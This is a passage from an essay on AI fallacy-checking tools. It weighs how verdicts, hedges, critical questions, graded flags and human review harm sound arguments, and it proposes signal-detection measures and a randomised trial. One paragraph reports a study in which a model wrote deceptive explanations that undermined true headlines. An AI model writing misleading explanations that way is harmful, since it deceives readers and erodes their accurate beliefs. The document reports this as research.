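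People who were asked about assumptions were more accurate than people who were asked what-if questions, but the difference was small (an effect size of 0.12, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). This is mildly encouraging for a checker that asks for the missing premise, because a missing premise is an assumption. The scoring lowers the accuracy of participants who find fault with a good plan, which makes it fairer to sound work than a test made up only of errors. But participants judged plans rather than arguments, and someone reviewing a plan for their own project has more reason to think about it than someone scrolling through comments.

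Readers may also dislike being made to think, and those who find the questions tiresome can turn the tool off. Yao cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced people's overreliance on an AI but also made them rate the system less favourably.

### When the flag is wrong

A fact-checking AI that calls a true claim false makes a mistake similar to flagging a sound argument. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested ED2D, a system in which AI agents debate a claim using evidence and then explain the outcome to readers. When ED2D was right, its explanations helped people judge both true and false claims. When it labelled a true claim false, its explanation lowered people's belief in the claim and made their judgments less accurate.

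Some participants also read an explanation from Snopes, a fact-checking website. This helped them keep a more accurate view of the claims ED2D had got wrong, but ED2D's explanation cancelled part of the benefit. A human reviewer who finds a wrong flag should therefore remove it rather than post a correction underneath, which would probably undo only some of the harm.

An explanation can make a wrong label more harmful. In an experiment with 589 people, Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations undermined true headlines more than a wrong label did by itself. A model wrote those explanations to mislead, so a checker's accidental mistakes may be less persuasive. But a checker that wrongly flags the climatologist will still give a reason, such as that experts are often wrong, and that reason may convince people who would have ignored the word "fallacious".

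These experiments compared labels and explanations, not questions. A question usually gives the reader less to be persuaded by, so there is reason to expect a mistaken question to do less harm than a mistaken label or explanation. The exception is a question that contains a whole counterargument, like the one about the Equality Bill.

People sometimes accept an AI's judgment over their own when the AI is wrong. Lim and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people tended to adopt an AI's credibility rating of a post even when they had been right and the AI was wrong. In Yao's experiment, participants judged short news-style items, saw an AI's advice and judged the items again. When the advice was wrong, their final judgment agreed with it about 61% of the time. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's prediction made almost no difference. Some of those participants would have been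 wrong without any advice, so the 61% figure does not measure how many people the AI misled.

### What a hedge changes

*Skeptik* hedges its flags with "This may be an example of...". Arizona State University's *When facts aren't enough* describes two kinds of test of the tool: case studies of articles on subjects such as climate change and public health, and a comparison with ratings of news outlets' bias. The more biased an outlet was rated, the more fallacies *Skeptik* found in it.

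Neither test measures what readers do with the hedge. The comparison is also weak evidence that the flags are correct. Biased outlets probably publish more opinion pieces, which contain more arguments than plain reports, so even a checker that flagged arguments at random would flag these outlets more often.

Yao tested a version of the advice that was closer to a hedge. It revealed the influential words one at a time and added a cautionary cue. Participants who saw it agreed with wrong advice less often, but they may also have agreed less with right advice. The evidence for both effects is limited because the AI was wrong on few items in the experiment. None of the versions improved overall accuracy.

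We would expect that trade-off if readers discount every hedged flag by the same amount. In the earlier example of 1,000 arguments, the best system in the Touché competition flagged 152 sound arguments and 78 fallacies. The table uses invented figures for the share of readers who follow a flag, and shows how many of these arguments readers would reject, on average, if a hedge halved that share.

| Readers who follow the flag | Sound arguments rejected | Fallacies rejected |
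|---|---|---|
| 60%, plain verdict | 91 | 47 |
| 30%, hedged verdict | 46 | 23 |

The hedge halves both the harm and the benefit of the flags, and readers still reject about two sound arguments for every fallacy they reject. This is an improvement if wrong flags do a lot of harm, but showing fewer flags would have much the same effect. A hedge would do better only if readers discounted wrong flags more than right ones, for example because it prompted them to reread the argument and notice that the person cited is a climatologist.

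Softer labels seem to affect readers less. Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found that tagging false headlines "Rated false" reduced belief in them more than tagging them "Disputed" did. "Disputed" would probably also do less harm than "Rated false" to a true headline, but this finding covers only false ones.

### Questions that insinuate

The main objection to critical questions is that merely asking about a fault can make readers suspect it. Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues (1981) tested this in *Incrimination Through Innuendo* by showing people newspaper headlines about unfamiliar individuals. Some headlines stated that the person was linked to wrongdoing, while others only asked whether the person was. The questions damaged people's impressions of the individuals nearly as much as the statements did. When the headlines came from a less credible newspaper,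 the statements lost much of their effect, but the questions lost less.

The finding about credibility suggests that readers can't count on distrust of the checker to protect them. A reader may dismiss "This is fallacious" from a tool with a poor record, but "Is Lind really an expert?" contains no claim to dismiss, so the reader is left wondering about Lind.

However, the participants knew nothing else about the people named in those headlines and could not find out more, whereas someone who sees "Is the person cited an expert on sea ice?" next to the climatologist's argument can find the answer in the text. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the comment about Lind, where the text contains no answer. The experiment also concerned accusations against people. A question about whether four stages of a slippery slope follow from one another does not insult anybody, and it may be less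 damaging for that reason.

One possible remedy is neutral wording. *FallacyCheck* (Kronhardt, Zilt and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that finds suspected fallacies in news articles and displays a "non-leading" question about each. In a preliminary evaluation, 16 high-school students found the tool easy to use and thought the questions stimulated critical thinking. They would mostly not have asked such questions without the tool.

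These are the students' opinions of the tool, so they don't show whether students accept a sound argument after reading a question about it. Neutral wording may not be enough in any case, because *FallacyCheck* displays a question only where it has detected a fallacy. Students who notice this will treat any question as a warning, however politely it is phrased. A developer could weaken this signal by also showing questions beside some arguments where the tool detects no fallacy, but that would give readers more to read and might make some of them suspicious of those arguments too.

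Another remedy is to ask questions whose answers could strengthen the argument. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) does this for people predicting whether a house sold at a high price. In its example, someone is 76% confident that the price was high because the house is large and in good condition. The system asks how their confidence would change if they also considered the three bedrooms, and they raise it to 79%. Only after they answer does the system show that its own confidence would rise by 11 percentage points. It can also ask about features that would count against the prediction.

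A checker could use the same method for the comment about Lind by asking, "How would your view change if Lind had spent twenty years measuring sea ice? What if Lind had never studied it?" A reader learns from these questions that Lind's experience matters, without getting a hint about what it is. As with human reviewers, asking first also lets readers form an opinion before they see the checker's.

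### Warier readers and unmarked arguments

Flags may also change how people see the arguments around them. Lim and colleagues had 18 people use *Iffy-Or-Not* in an online forum and then interviewed them. The users became more attentive to comments and more cynical about them. Many liked the suggested searches and found that the questions broadened their perspective. Some disliked the tool because it did not suit their way of thinking or their reasons for visiting a forum.

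Attention helps readers recognize a sound argument, for example by noticing that its source is a climatologist, while cynicism leads them to doubt the climatologist anyway. To tell which effect was larger, we would need to know how the same users judged sound comments. A study of 18 people that relies largely on interviews can show that cynicism is a risk but cannot measure how much harm it does.

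Besides highlighting passages, *Iffy-Or-Not* displays the number of fallacies it has found on the page. This may encourage cynicism, because the count works as a warning about the whole page. Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles on social media, shown before any headlines, reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Tags on specific headlines did not reduce belief in untagged true headlines.

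This is some support for attaching each flag to a specific passage and not showing a total. A reader who sees "7 fallacies found" at the top of a comment thread may distrust the climatologist's argument even if the checker did not flag it. If the checker's error rates resemble those in the earlier example, most of the seven flags are wrong.

Flags can also make unflagged content seem more credible. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false headlines and left others unmarked. People who saw these warnings judged the unmarked false headlines more accurate than people who saw no warnings did, apparently because they took a missing warning to mean that the headline had passed a check. Clayton and colleagues found no such effect from their tags, so its size probably depends on the setting. Lim and colleagues list this effect among the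 ways their own tool might backfire.

The effect is partly welcome for sound arguments, since most unmarked arguments are sound and may gain credibility they deserve. Fallacies that the checker misses gain credibility too. A wrong flag hurts a sound argument both directly and by making the unmarked arguments around it look better by comparison.

Pennycook and colleagues eliminated the implied truth effect by also marking some true headlines as verified, which showed readers that an unmarked headline had not necessarily been checked. A fallacy checker could display "no fault found" beside some arguments. In the example of 1,000 arguments, the best Touché system left 770 unflagged, of which 22 were fallacies. The label would therefore be right 97% of the time, compared with 90% if every argument received it. It would not help the 152 sound arguments that the system wrongly flagged.

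### Tools that teach

*Developing Misinformation Immunity* (Musi, Carmi and colleagues, 2023) describes two chatbots, the Fake News Immunity Chatbot and the Vaccinating News Chatbot, that teach people to recognise fallacious arguments in the news for themselves. Users thought the chatbots improved their critical thinking. But people can feel more critical after learning to reject good arguments along with bad ones, so the users' opinion is little evidence of how they would treat the climatologist.

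*LFTutor*, the tutoring program described at the start, has a similar problem. Shi and colleagues tested it with simulated students and then with 20 people, who talked to it and rated it against ordinary language models. It did better than the ordinary models in both tests, but the tests measured the quality of the tutoring, not what people learned. All the passages were also fallacious. In a pilot study, they found that 53% of conversations with an ordinary model contained no explicit challenge to the student. They treated this as a fault, but it would not be one if the passage were sound.

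*LFTutor* also records the points on which it and the student disagree. If a student repeats an example or assumption, the program requests a new one, which stops the student from defending a fallacy by repetition. But a student defending the climatologist's argument has only one very good answer, that the person cited studies sea ice. If the tutor rejects it the first time, the student has to replace it with something weaker.

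Few of these studies follow people for longer than a session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks and reported results for real and fabricated news separately. In each of three sessions, participants judged news headlines with images, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot. The chatbot mostly tried to persuade people of the right answer, using evidence from web searches.

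Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate on the items they discussed with the chatbot. When they then judged new items without it, however, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline was on fabricated items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same, so participants had become worse at spotting fakes on their own rather than more suspicious in general.

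The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so it can't show whether accuracy would have fallen anyway. Rani and colleagues had also removed the items their system misjudged. When participants started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations. That is a good result when the chatbot is right about every item, but it suggests that a convincing checker with Touché's error rates could persuade many people to reject sound arguments.

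Rani and colleagues also looked at what the chatbot did in each conversation about fabricated news. Where it asked guiding questions more often, people tended to be more accurate before getting its help (a correlation of 0.46) but slightly less accurate while using it (−0.18). The researchers suggest that questions may help people learn to judge news for themselves. Causation could also run the other way, with the chatbot asking more questions of people who were already good at the task. Testing this would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to a questioning or a persuading chatbot.

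### How people read a grade

People have used graded warnings in control rooms and cockpits for much longer than on web pages. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988), people did a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for a signal. An automatic monitor used colours or a synthetic voice to tell them how likely a signal was. These graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

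*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) later compared graded alarms directly with yes-or-no ones. People trusted the graded alarm more and did better with it, both at responding to alarms and at a second task. They did best when they could also check the underlying data. Someone reading an article also has to divide their attention, because they want to follow the story and can only stop to examine a few arguments. A grade could help them decide which flags are worth stopping for.

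The comparison has limits. An operator meets the same alarm many times and can learn what each level means, while a reader may see only a few flags in a week and rarely finds out which were right. False alarms also affect them differently. An operator who checks one loses a little time and then knows that nothing is wrong, but a reader who doesn't check may go on doubting the climatologist.

Readers also judge an AI's confidence by the length and wording of its explanations, not just by a numerical score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the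 explanations so that their wording matched the model's confidence, people estimated accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

That last result is the best evidence that a graded flag can help readers more than a uniform hedge. Wording that varies with the checker's confidence can help a reader tell strong flags from weak ones, if that confidence is informative, whereas "This may be an example of..." reads the same on every flag. It also follows that a checker should keep its explanations short when it is unsure. Three paragraphs on the dangers of appealing to authority may convince a reader that the climatologist's argument is bad, even with "35%" printed above them.

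Better-informed trust doesn't always lead to better decisions. Yao cites a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which seeing a model's confidence helped people tell its more certain predictions from its less certain ones, but did not automatically make their joint decisions with the model more accurate. Readers who have no more information than the checker can't resolve a doubtful case just by learning that it is doubtful. They still have to find the missing facts, such as who Lind is.

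Some tools display an overall accuracy figure instead of a grade for each flag. Lim and colleagues told users that the model behind *Iffy-Or-Not* had been 84% accurate in tests of fallacy detection. The share of its flags that are right could be much lower, though a reader may assume it is also 84%. If 10% of arguments are fallacious, and a checker catches 84% of those and correctly passes 84% of sound arguments, only 37% of its flags are right. Tools should show readers the share of flags that are right, measured on material like the page they are reading.

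Even a figure for a single item can be ambiguous. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, a label shown to participants read that the AI had judged a claim "to be False, with 31% certainty". Some people will read no further than "False", while others may work out that a 31% chance of being false leaves a 69% chance of being true, which would make "False" a strange label. The climatologist's flag in the opening example has the same fault, because it reads "Possible appeal to authority" and gives a 35% chance that the reasoning is fallacious, when the argument is more likely to be sound. A checker that shows anything at that level should put the likelier possibility first, as in "Probably sound, but check the source."

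The same experiment uses a measure that suits graded flags. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, instead of having to call each claim true or false. Those who wanted more research said whether they thought the AI was wrong or needed more information to decide. A low grade on the climatologist's argument does little harm if it leads a reader to look up the climatologist's work, and the same grade on the comment about Lind is useful if the reader then looks up Lind. A test that only measures whether people accept the argument would count a reader who is still checking as having rejected it.

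## Testing whether a design spares sound arguments

Most of the user studies described so far used only faulty arguments or asked people what they thought of a tool, so a developer who wants to know whether a design spares sound arguments will probably have to test it. The harm a design does is the number of sound arguments it marks multiplied by the average harm of a mark. The developer can count the marks by running the checker on sound arguments, but measuring the harm of each mark requires tests with readers and authors.

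### Assembling the test arguments

Singh and colleagues propose a five-step audit for fallacy benchmarks, which also works as a recipe for test material:

1. Map each fallacy to its argumentation scheme and the critical question it fails.
2. Check how many scheme-matched arguments the existing sound examples contain.
3. Write more where they are scarce.
4. Validate the new arguments.
5. Measure how often the checker flags the old and new sound arguments, and which fallacy it names.

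The mapping is simple for appeal to authority but less so for false dilemma, appeal to nature and appeal to worse problems, so a developer should report results for each fallacy separately.

In the second step, two people sort a sample of the existing examples without seeing the checker's output. Singh and colleagues' coders agreed on 86.3% of the texts, but when one coder called a text scheme-matched, the other agreed only about half the time. Coders should therefore discuss their disagreements and leave out any text they can't agree on. Searching by hand doesn't help much, since the coders confirmed only 10 of 25 promising candidates.

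In the third step, Singh and colleagues' language model had to repair each fallacy without changing its conclusion, and could give an expert only the minimum credential. To repair a hasty generalization, it had to supply an adequate sample instead of softening the conclusion with "might". Without such rules, a checker could pass the sound arguments just because they list more credentials or use more cautious wording.

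They decided not to make small edits to the fallacies, because a checker might react to the leftover wording. Edited pairs are still useful for tests with readers. The climatologist's and the host's arguments differ only in who makes the forecast, so any difference in how readers treat them must come from that.

In the fourth step, a model from a different developer removed 128 of the matched arguments written for CoCoLoFa, nearly all because they no longer followed the intended scheme. People then checked nine of the remaining arguments for each of the eight fallacies. They accepted all nine for six of the fallacies, but only seven for appeal to authority and six for hasty generalization. Hundreds of readers may see the same argument in a trial, so people should check every argument beforehand.

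The fifth step needs some adapting for checkers that don't give verdicts. If the checker asks critical questions, the developer can count how many sound arguments receive a question and how many of those questions the text already answers. With graded flags, the developer records the grades, and with human review, the developer counts the arguments that go to a reviewer. The developer should also run the checker on the original fallacies.

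Singh and colleagues have released Scheme Foils, which includes 1,042 scheme-matched arguments from CoCoLoFa and Reddit topics. A developer whose checker covers the same eight fallacies can use these rather than write a full set. Touché's non-fallacious arguments are a useful second source because they began as real comments. Both sets are public, so newer models may have been trained on them, and it is worth writing some new arguments too.

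### What to measure in people

The main outcome to measure for readers is how much a flag lowers their confidence in a sound argument. Readers should answer "How well do the reasons given support the conclusion?" on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than judge whether the conclusion is true. They should also have the option, described earlier, of looking for more information before deciding.

The test for authors measures the share who drop or weaken a good argument. Authors submit an argument, see the checker's output and may revise the argument. Judges then compare the two versions without knowing which came first. If an argument refers to an unnamed climatologist, deleting the reference counts as weakening the argument, while adding the climatologist's name counts as improving it.

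The developer should also record how long people spend on each flag. At 20 seconds each, 500 questions take nearly three hours to answer, compared with 51 minutes for 152 verdicts. Finally, the test has to measure how many fallacies people still reject.

### Separating judgment from suspicion

Signal detection theory can distinguish better judgment from the general suspicion described in the previous section. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of Second World War radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane.

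The theory assumes that each argument seems faulty to some degree to the person or program judging it. Fallacies seem more faulty on average than sound arguments, but the two groups overlap. The judge rejects every argument that seems more faulty than some cut-off. The distance between the groups represents how well the judge can tell sound arguments from fallacious ones, and the position of the cut-off represents how ready the judge is to doubt arguments in general.

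Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of fallacies that the judge rejects, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of sound arguments that the judge rejects. Then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0. A *d′* of 0 means the judge can't tell the groups apart. A negative *c* means the judge is quick to reject, and a positive *c* means the judge is reluctant to do so.

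The best system on Touché's base texts had a hit rate of about 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.17. Since *z*(0.78) is 0.772 and *z*(0.17) is −0.954, *d′* is 1.73 and *c* is 0.09. The system separates the groups fairly well and is very slightly biased against flagging. The table also includes the organisers' baseline, from Touché (2026), and the invented readers from the previous section.

| Judge | Fallacies rejected | Sound arguments rejected | *d′* | *c* |
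|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Touché system | 78% | 17% | 1.73 | 0.09 |
| Organisers' baseline | 77.4% | 77.1% | 0.01 | −0.75 |
| Readers with no tool | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Readers whose judgment improves | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| Readers who become suspicious | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.14 |

The baseline's *d′* is almost 0 because its hit and false-alarm rates are nearly equal. Both invented tools raise readers' hit rate to 75%, but one raises *d′* while the other hardly changes it and only makes readers more ready to doubt.

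A tool can raise *d′* by making readers better at telling fallacies from sound arguments, yet still lead them to reject more sound arguments. If readers went from rejecting 60% of fallacies and 20% of sound arguments to rejecting 90% and 30%, *d′* would rise from 1.09 to 1.81, but they would reject 50% more sound arguments. A developer should therefore report the false-alarm rate alongside *d′* and *c*.

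### What happened with misinformation games

Studies of misinformation show how easily researchers can mistake suspicion for better judgment. In the browser game *Bad News*, players act as fake-news producers and learn common tricks for misleading people. Several studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable afterwards, and concluded that the game helped them spot it. One of these studies left ratings of true news out of its main analysis, and another did not report them at all.

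Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using ratings of both true and fake news. The table shows the average change, in standardised units, for people who played one of these games and for those who played Tetris or no game. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

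| Change in | Misinformation game | Tetris or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell true from fake | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Tendency to rate news as false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Players were significantly more ready to call any news false (*p* = 0.012), but their ability to tell true news from false did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.606). Most of what had looked like learning was this greater suspicion, though the games may still have taught players something.

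Studies still disagree about whether training people to spot misinformation improves their discrimination or only makes them more suspicious. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious. Stafford finds this fairly convincing but points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies, which could share a flaw. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments, reports that this kind of training made people stricter but no better at telling true from false. For a fallacy checker, it would help if a second team wrote some of the test arguments and ran its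 own trial.

The choice of items can also create a false improvement. In one large Indian study of *Bad News*, players got better at telling true from fake, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the sets in the opposite order to about half of their 150 Indian participants and found no reliable change in players' ability to tell true from fake or in their suspicion. Their sample was much smaller, but swapping the order takes no extra effort, and a trial of fallacy flags should do the same with its sets of arguments.

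Confidence ratings raise a further problem because readers can use the same scale differently. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) illustrate this with essay marks in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. When Higham moved from Canada to Britain, he had to lower his average mark from about 70% to 62%, although his opinion of the essays had not changed. In one of the paper's models, the gap between average ratings of true and fake news more than doubles when people mostly use the ends of a seven-point scale, although their ability to tell the two apart stays the same.

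Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the ordering measure used earlier for graded flags. AUROC hardly changed in their models, but it cannot show whether a general fall in ratings reflects real doubt. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* also found more suspicion but little if any gain in discrimination, and it leaves open whether players believed the posts less or only used the scale differently. Asking readers both to rate the argument and to say whether they would rely on it would give some evidence on this.

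### How mild a question has to be

In the earlier example of 1,000 arguments, the best Touché system gives wrong verdicts on 152 of the 900 sound ones. If each wrong verdict does one unit of harm to a sound argument, the total harm is 152 units.

A checker that asks questions may question many more arguments, because it can use the lower threshold described earlier. Suppose it questions 500 of the sound arguments, and each question does *q* units of harm. It does less harm than the verdicts if 500*q* is less than 152, so *q* must be below 0.304, or about 30% of a verdict's harm. At 40%, the questions would do 200 units of harm, more than the verdicts they replaced.

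The fewer questions the checker asks about sound arguments, the more harm each question can do before questions become worse than verdicts. With 250 questions, the limit is 61% of the harm done by a verdict. With 152, any question milder than a verdict is an improvement. Discarding questions that the text already answers may therefore protect sound arguments more than careful wording does.

The same calculation works for grades and deferral. Suppose the checker gives a high grade to 50 sound arguments and 50 fallacies, a middle grade to 102 sound arguments and 28 fallacies, and a low grade to 348 sound arguments and 17 fallacies. This split is invented, but the high and middle grades together match the best Touché system's flags, and all three grades together include the 500 sound arguments that get questions. One unit of benefit is the effect of a correct verdict on a fallacy.

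| Design | Assumptions | Harm to sound arguments | Benefit against fallacies | Harm per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | *By definition:* no effect | 0 | 0 | – |
| Verdict | *From Touché's rates, assuming 10% of arguments are fallacious:* marks 152 sound arguments and 78 fallacies | 152 | 78 | 1.9 |
| Question | *Assumed:* appears on 500 sound arguments and 95 fallacies, with 20% of a verdict's effect on the former and 80% on the latter | 100 | 76 | 1.3 |
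| Grade | *Assumed:* high, middle and low grades have 100%, 50% and 10% of a verdict's effect | 136 | 66 | 2.1 |
| Deferral | *Assumed:* high grades become verdicts; a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time decides the middle ones, which stay unmarked until then; low grades stay hidden | 60 | 75 | 0.8 |

The ranking of the designs depends on the assumptions. The critical question does well here because it affects fallacies four times as much as sound arguments. If it had 40% of a verdict's effect on both, it would do 200 units of harm and 38 of benefit, which is more harm and less benefit than the verdict.

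Low grades weaken the graded design because they appear on 348 sound arguments. If each one did more than about 15% of the harm of a verdict, the design would do more harm than plain verdicts. Hiding the low grades would reduce the design's harm from 136 units to 101, while reducing its benefit only from 66 to 64.

Deferral has the lowest total harm in the table, which doesn't count the burden of its 130 reviews. It reduces harm by 92 units compared with verdicts, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of each review is equivalent to less than about 0.7 units of harm. Review also doesn't help the 50 sound arguments with high grades, which account for most of the remaining harm.

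None of the designs clearly beats showing no flags. If a wrong verdict is three times as bad as a missed fallacy, as in the earlier threshold example, a design is worth having only if it does less than a third of a unit of harm per unit of benefit, and even deferral does 0.8 units. Any trial should therefore include a group that sees no flags.

### A randomised trial

A trial can replace the assumed effects with measured ones. The developer randomly assigns readers to one of five arms: no flag, verdict, question, grade or deferral. Each reader sees 12 short comments, eight sound and four fallacious. In the verdict arm, four of the sound comments and two of the fallacious ones carry a flag, so a third of the flags are correct, as in the example. The trial includes correct flags because readers would soon learn to ignore flags that were always wrong.

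The question and grade arms mark the same six comments. The grades should come from a real checker, because invented grades that were always lower for sound arguments would make the design look better than it is. In the deferral arm, real reviewers judge the six comments beforehand, and readers see only the flags the reviewers uphold. Each comment should carry a flag for some readers and none for others.

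The main analysis compares average ratings of the flagged sound comments with ratings of the same comments in the no-flag arm. Because assignment is random, readers don't need to rate the comments before they see the flags. An early rating might commit them to an opinion and hide some of the flag's effect. Ratings of the four unflagged sound comments show whether flags also lower trust in nearby arguments.

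Readers in the test should get a fixed payment instead of a bonus for correct answers. The preprint on prebunking found that financial incentives improved discrimination, and ordinary readers of a comment thread aren't paid for correct answers.

The number of readers in each arm depends on the standard deviation of their scores, *σ*, and the smallest drop worth detecting, *δ*:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

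The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If *σ* is 25 points and *δ* is 5, the trial needs about 392 readers per arm, or 1,960 in all. Comparing four designs with the no-flag arm increases the risk of at least one false finding, and a standard correction for this raises the number to about 558 per arm.

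These samples are too small to show whether critical questions break even. If a verdict lowers confidence in a sound argument by 10 points, a critical question has to lower it by less than about 3 points. With 392 readers per arm, the margin of error on a difference is about 3.5 points either way. Detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,089 readers per arm.

Failing to find a drop doesn't show that there is none. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out a drop larger than a limit set in advance. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* describes such tests, run because earlier studies had suggested that inoculation makes people doubt true statements too. With a limit of 5 points and 392 readers per arm, an observed drop of 2 points would pass, but a drop of 3 would not.

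Testing how flags affect authors requires a separate trial, because authors respond to flags on their own work. If 10% of authors weaken a sound argument without any flag, detecting a rise to 20% among authors who see one takes about 196 authors per arm. The trial should include another arm that asks authors for the missing premise, since they are best placed to supply it.

### Results that would count against each design

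The developer should write down before the trial which results would count as failure.

For critical questions, one such result is that confidence in sound arguments drops by more than the break-even share of the drop a verdict causes, with that share calculated from the number of questions the checker actually asks. Another is that readers reject more fallacies but *d′* doesn't improve, as in the reanalysis of the misinformation games. It would also be a bad sign if readers lost as much confidence when the text already answered the question as when it didn't, since that would mean they were treating the question as an accusation.

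Asking writers for a missing premise fails if those with sound arguments delete evidence or abandon their conclusions more often than writers who see no flag. It also fails if the premises writers add make fallacies look better without supporting the conclusion.

A graded flag has no advantage over a binary verdict if readers react to 35% much as they do to 85%. If readers react differently but the checker gives the climatologist and the host similar grades, the problem is the checker's judgment. Designers should drop low grades if they reduce the credibility of sound arguments more than that of fallacies.

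Deferral fails if reviewers reject scheme-matched arguments nearly as often as the checker does, or if most wrong flags have grades so high that no reviewer sees them. A developer can find both problems before recruiting readers by giving reviewers the validated arguments and counting their mistakes.

Some results would count against all four alternatives. Binary verdicts from a more accurate checker might do less total harm than any of the alternatives while catching as many fallacies. Or the no-flag arm might do best once the developer has weighed harm against benefit, in which case the checker should stay off until its judgment improves.
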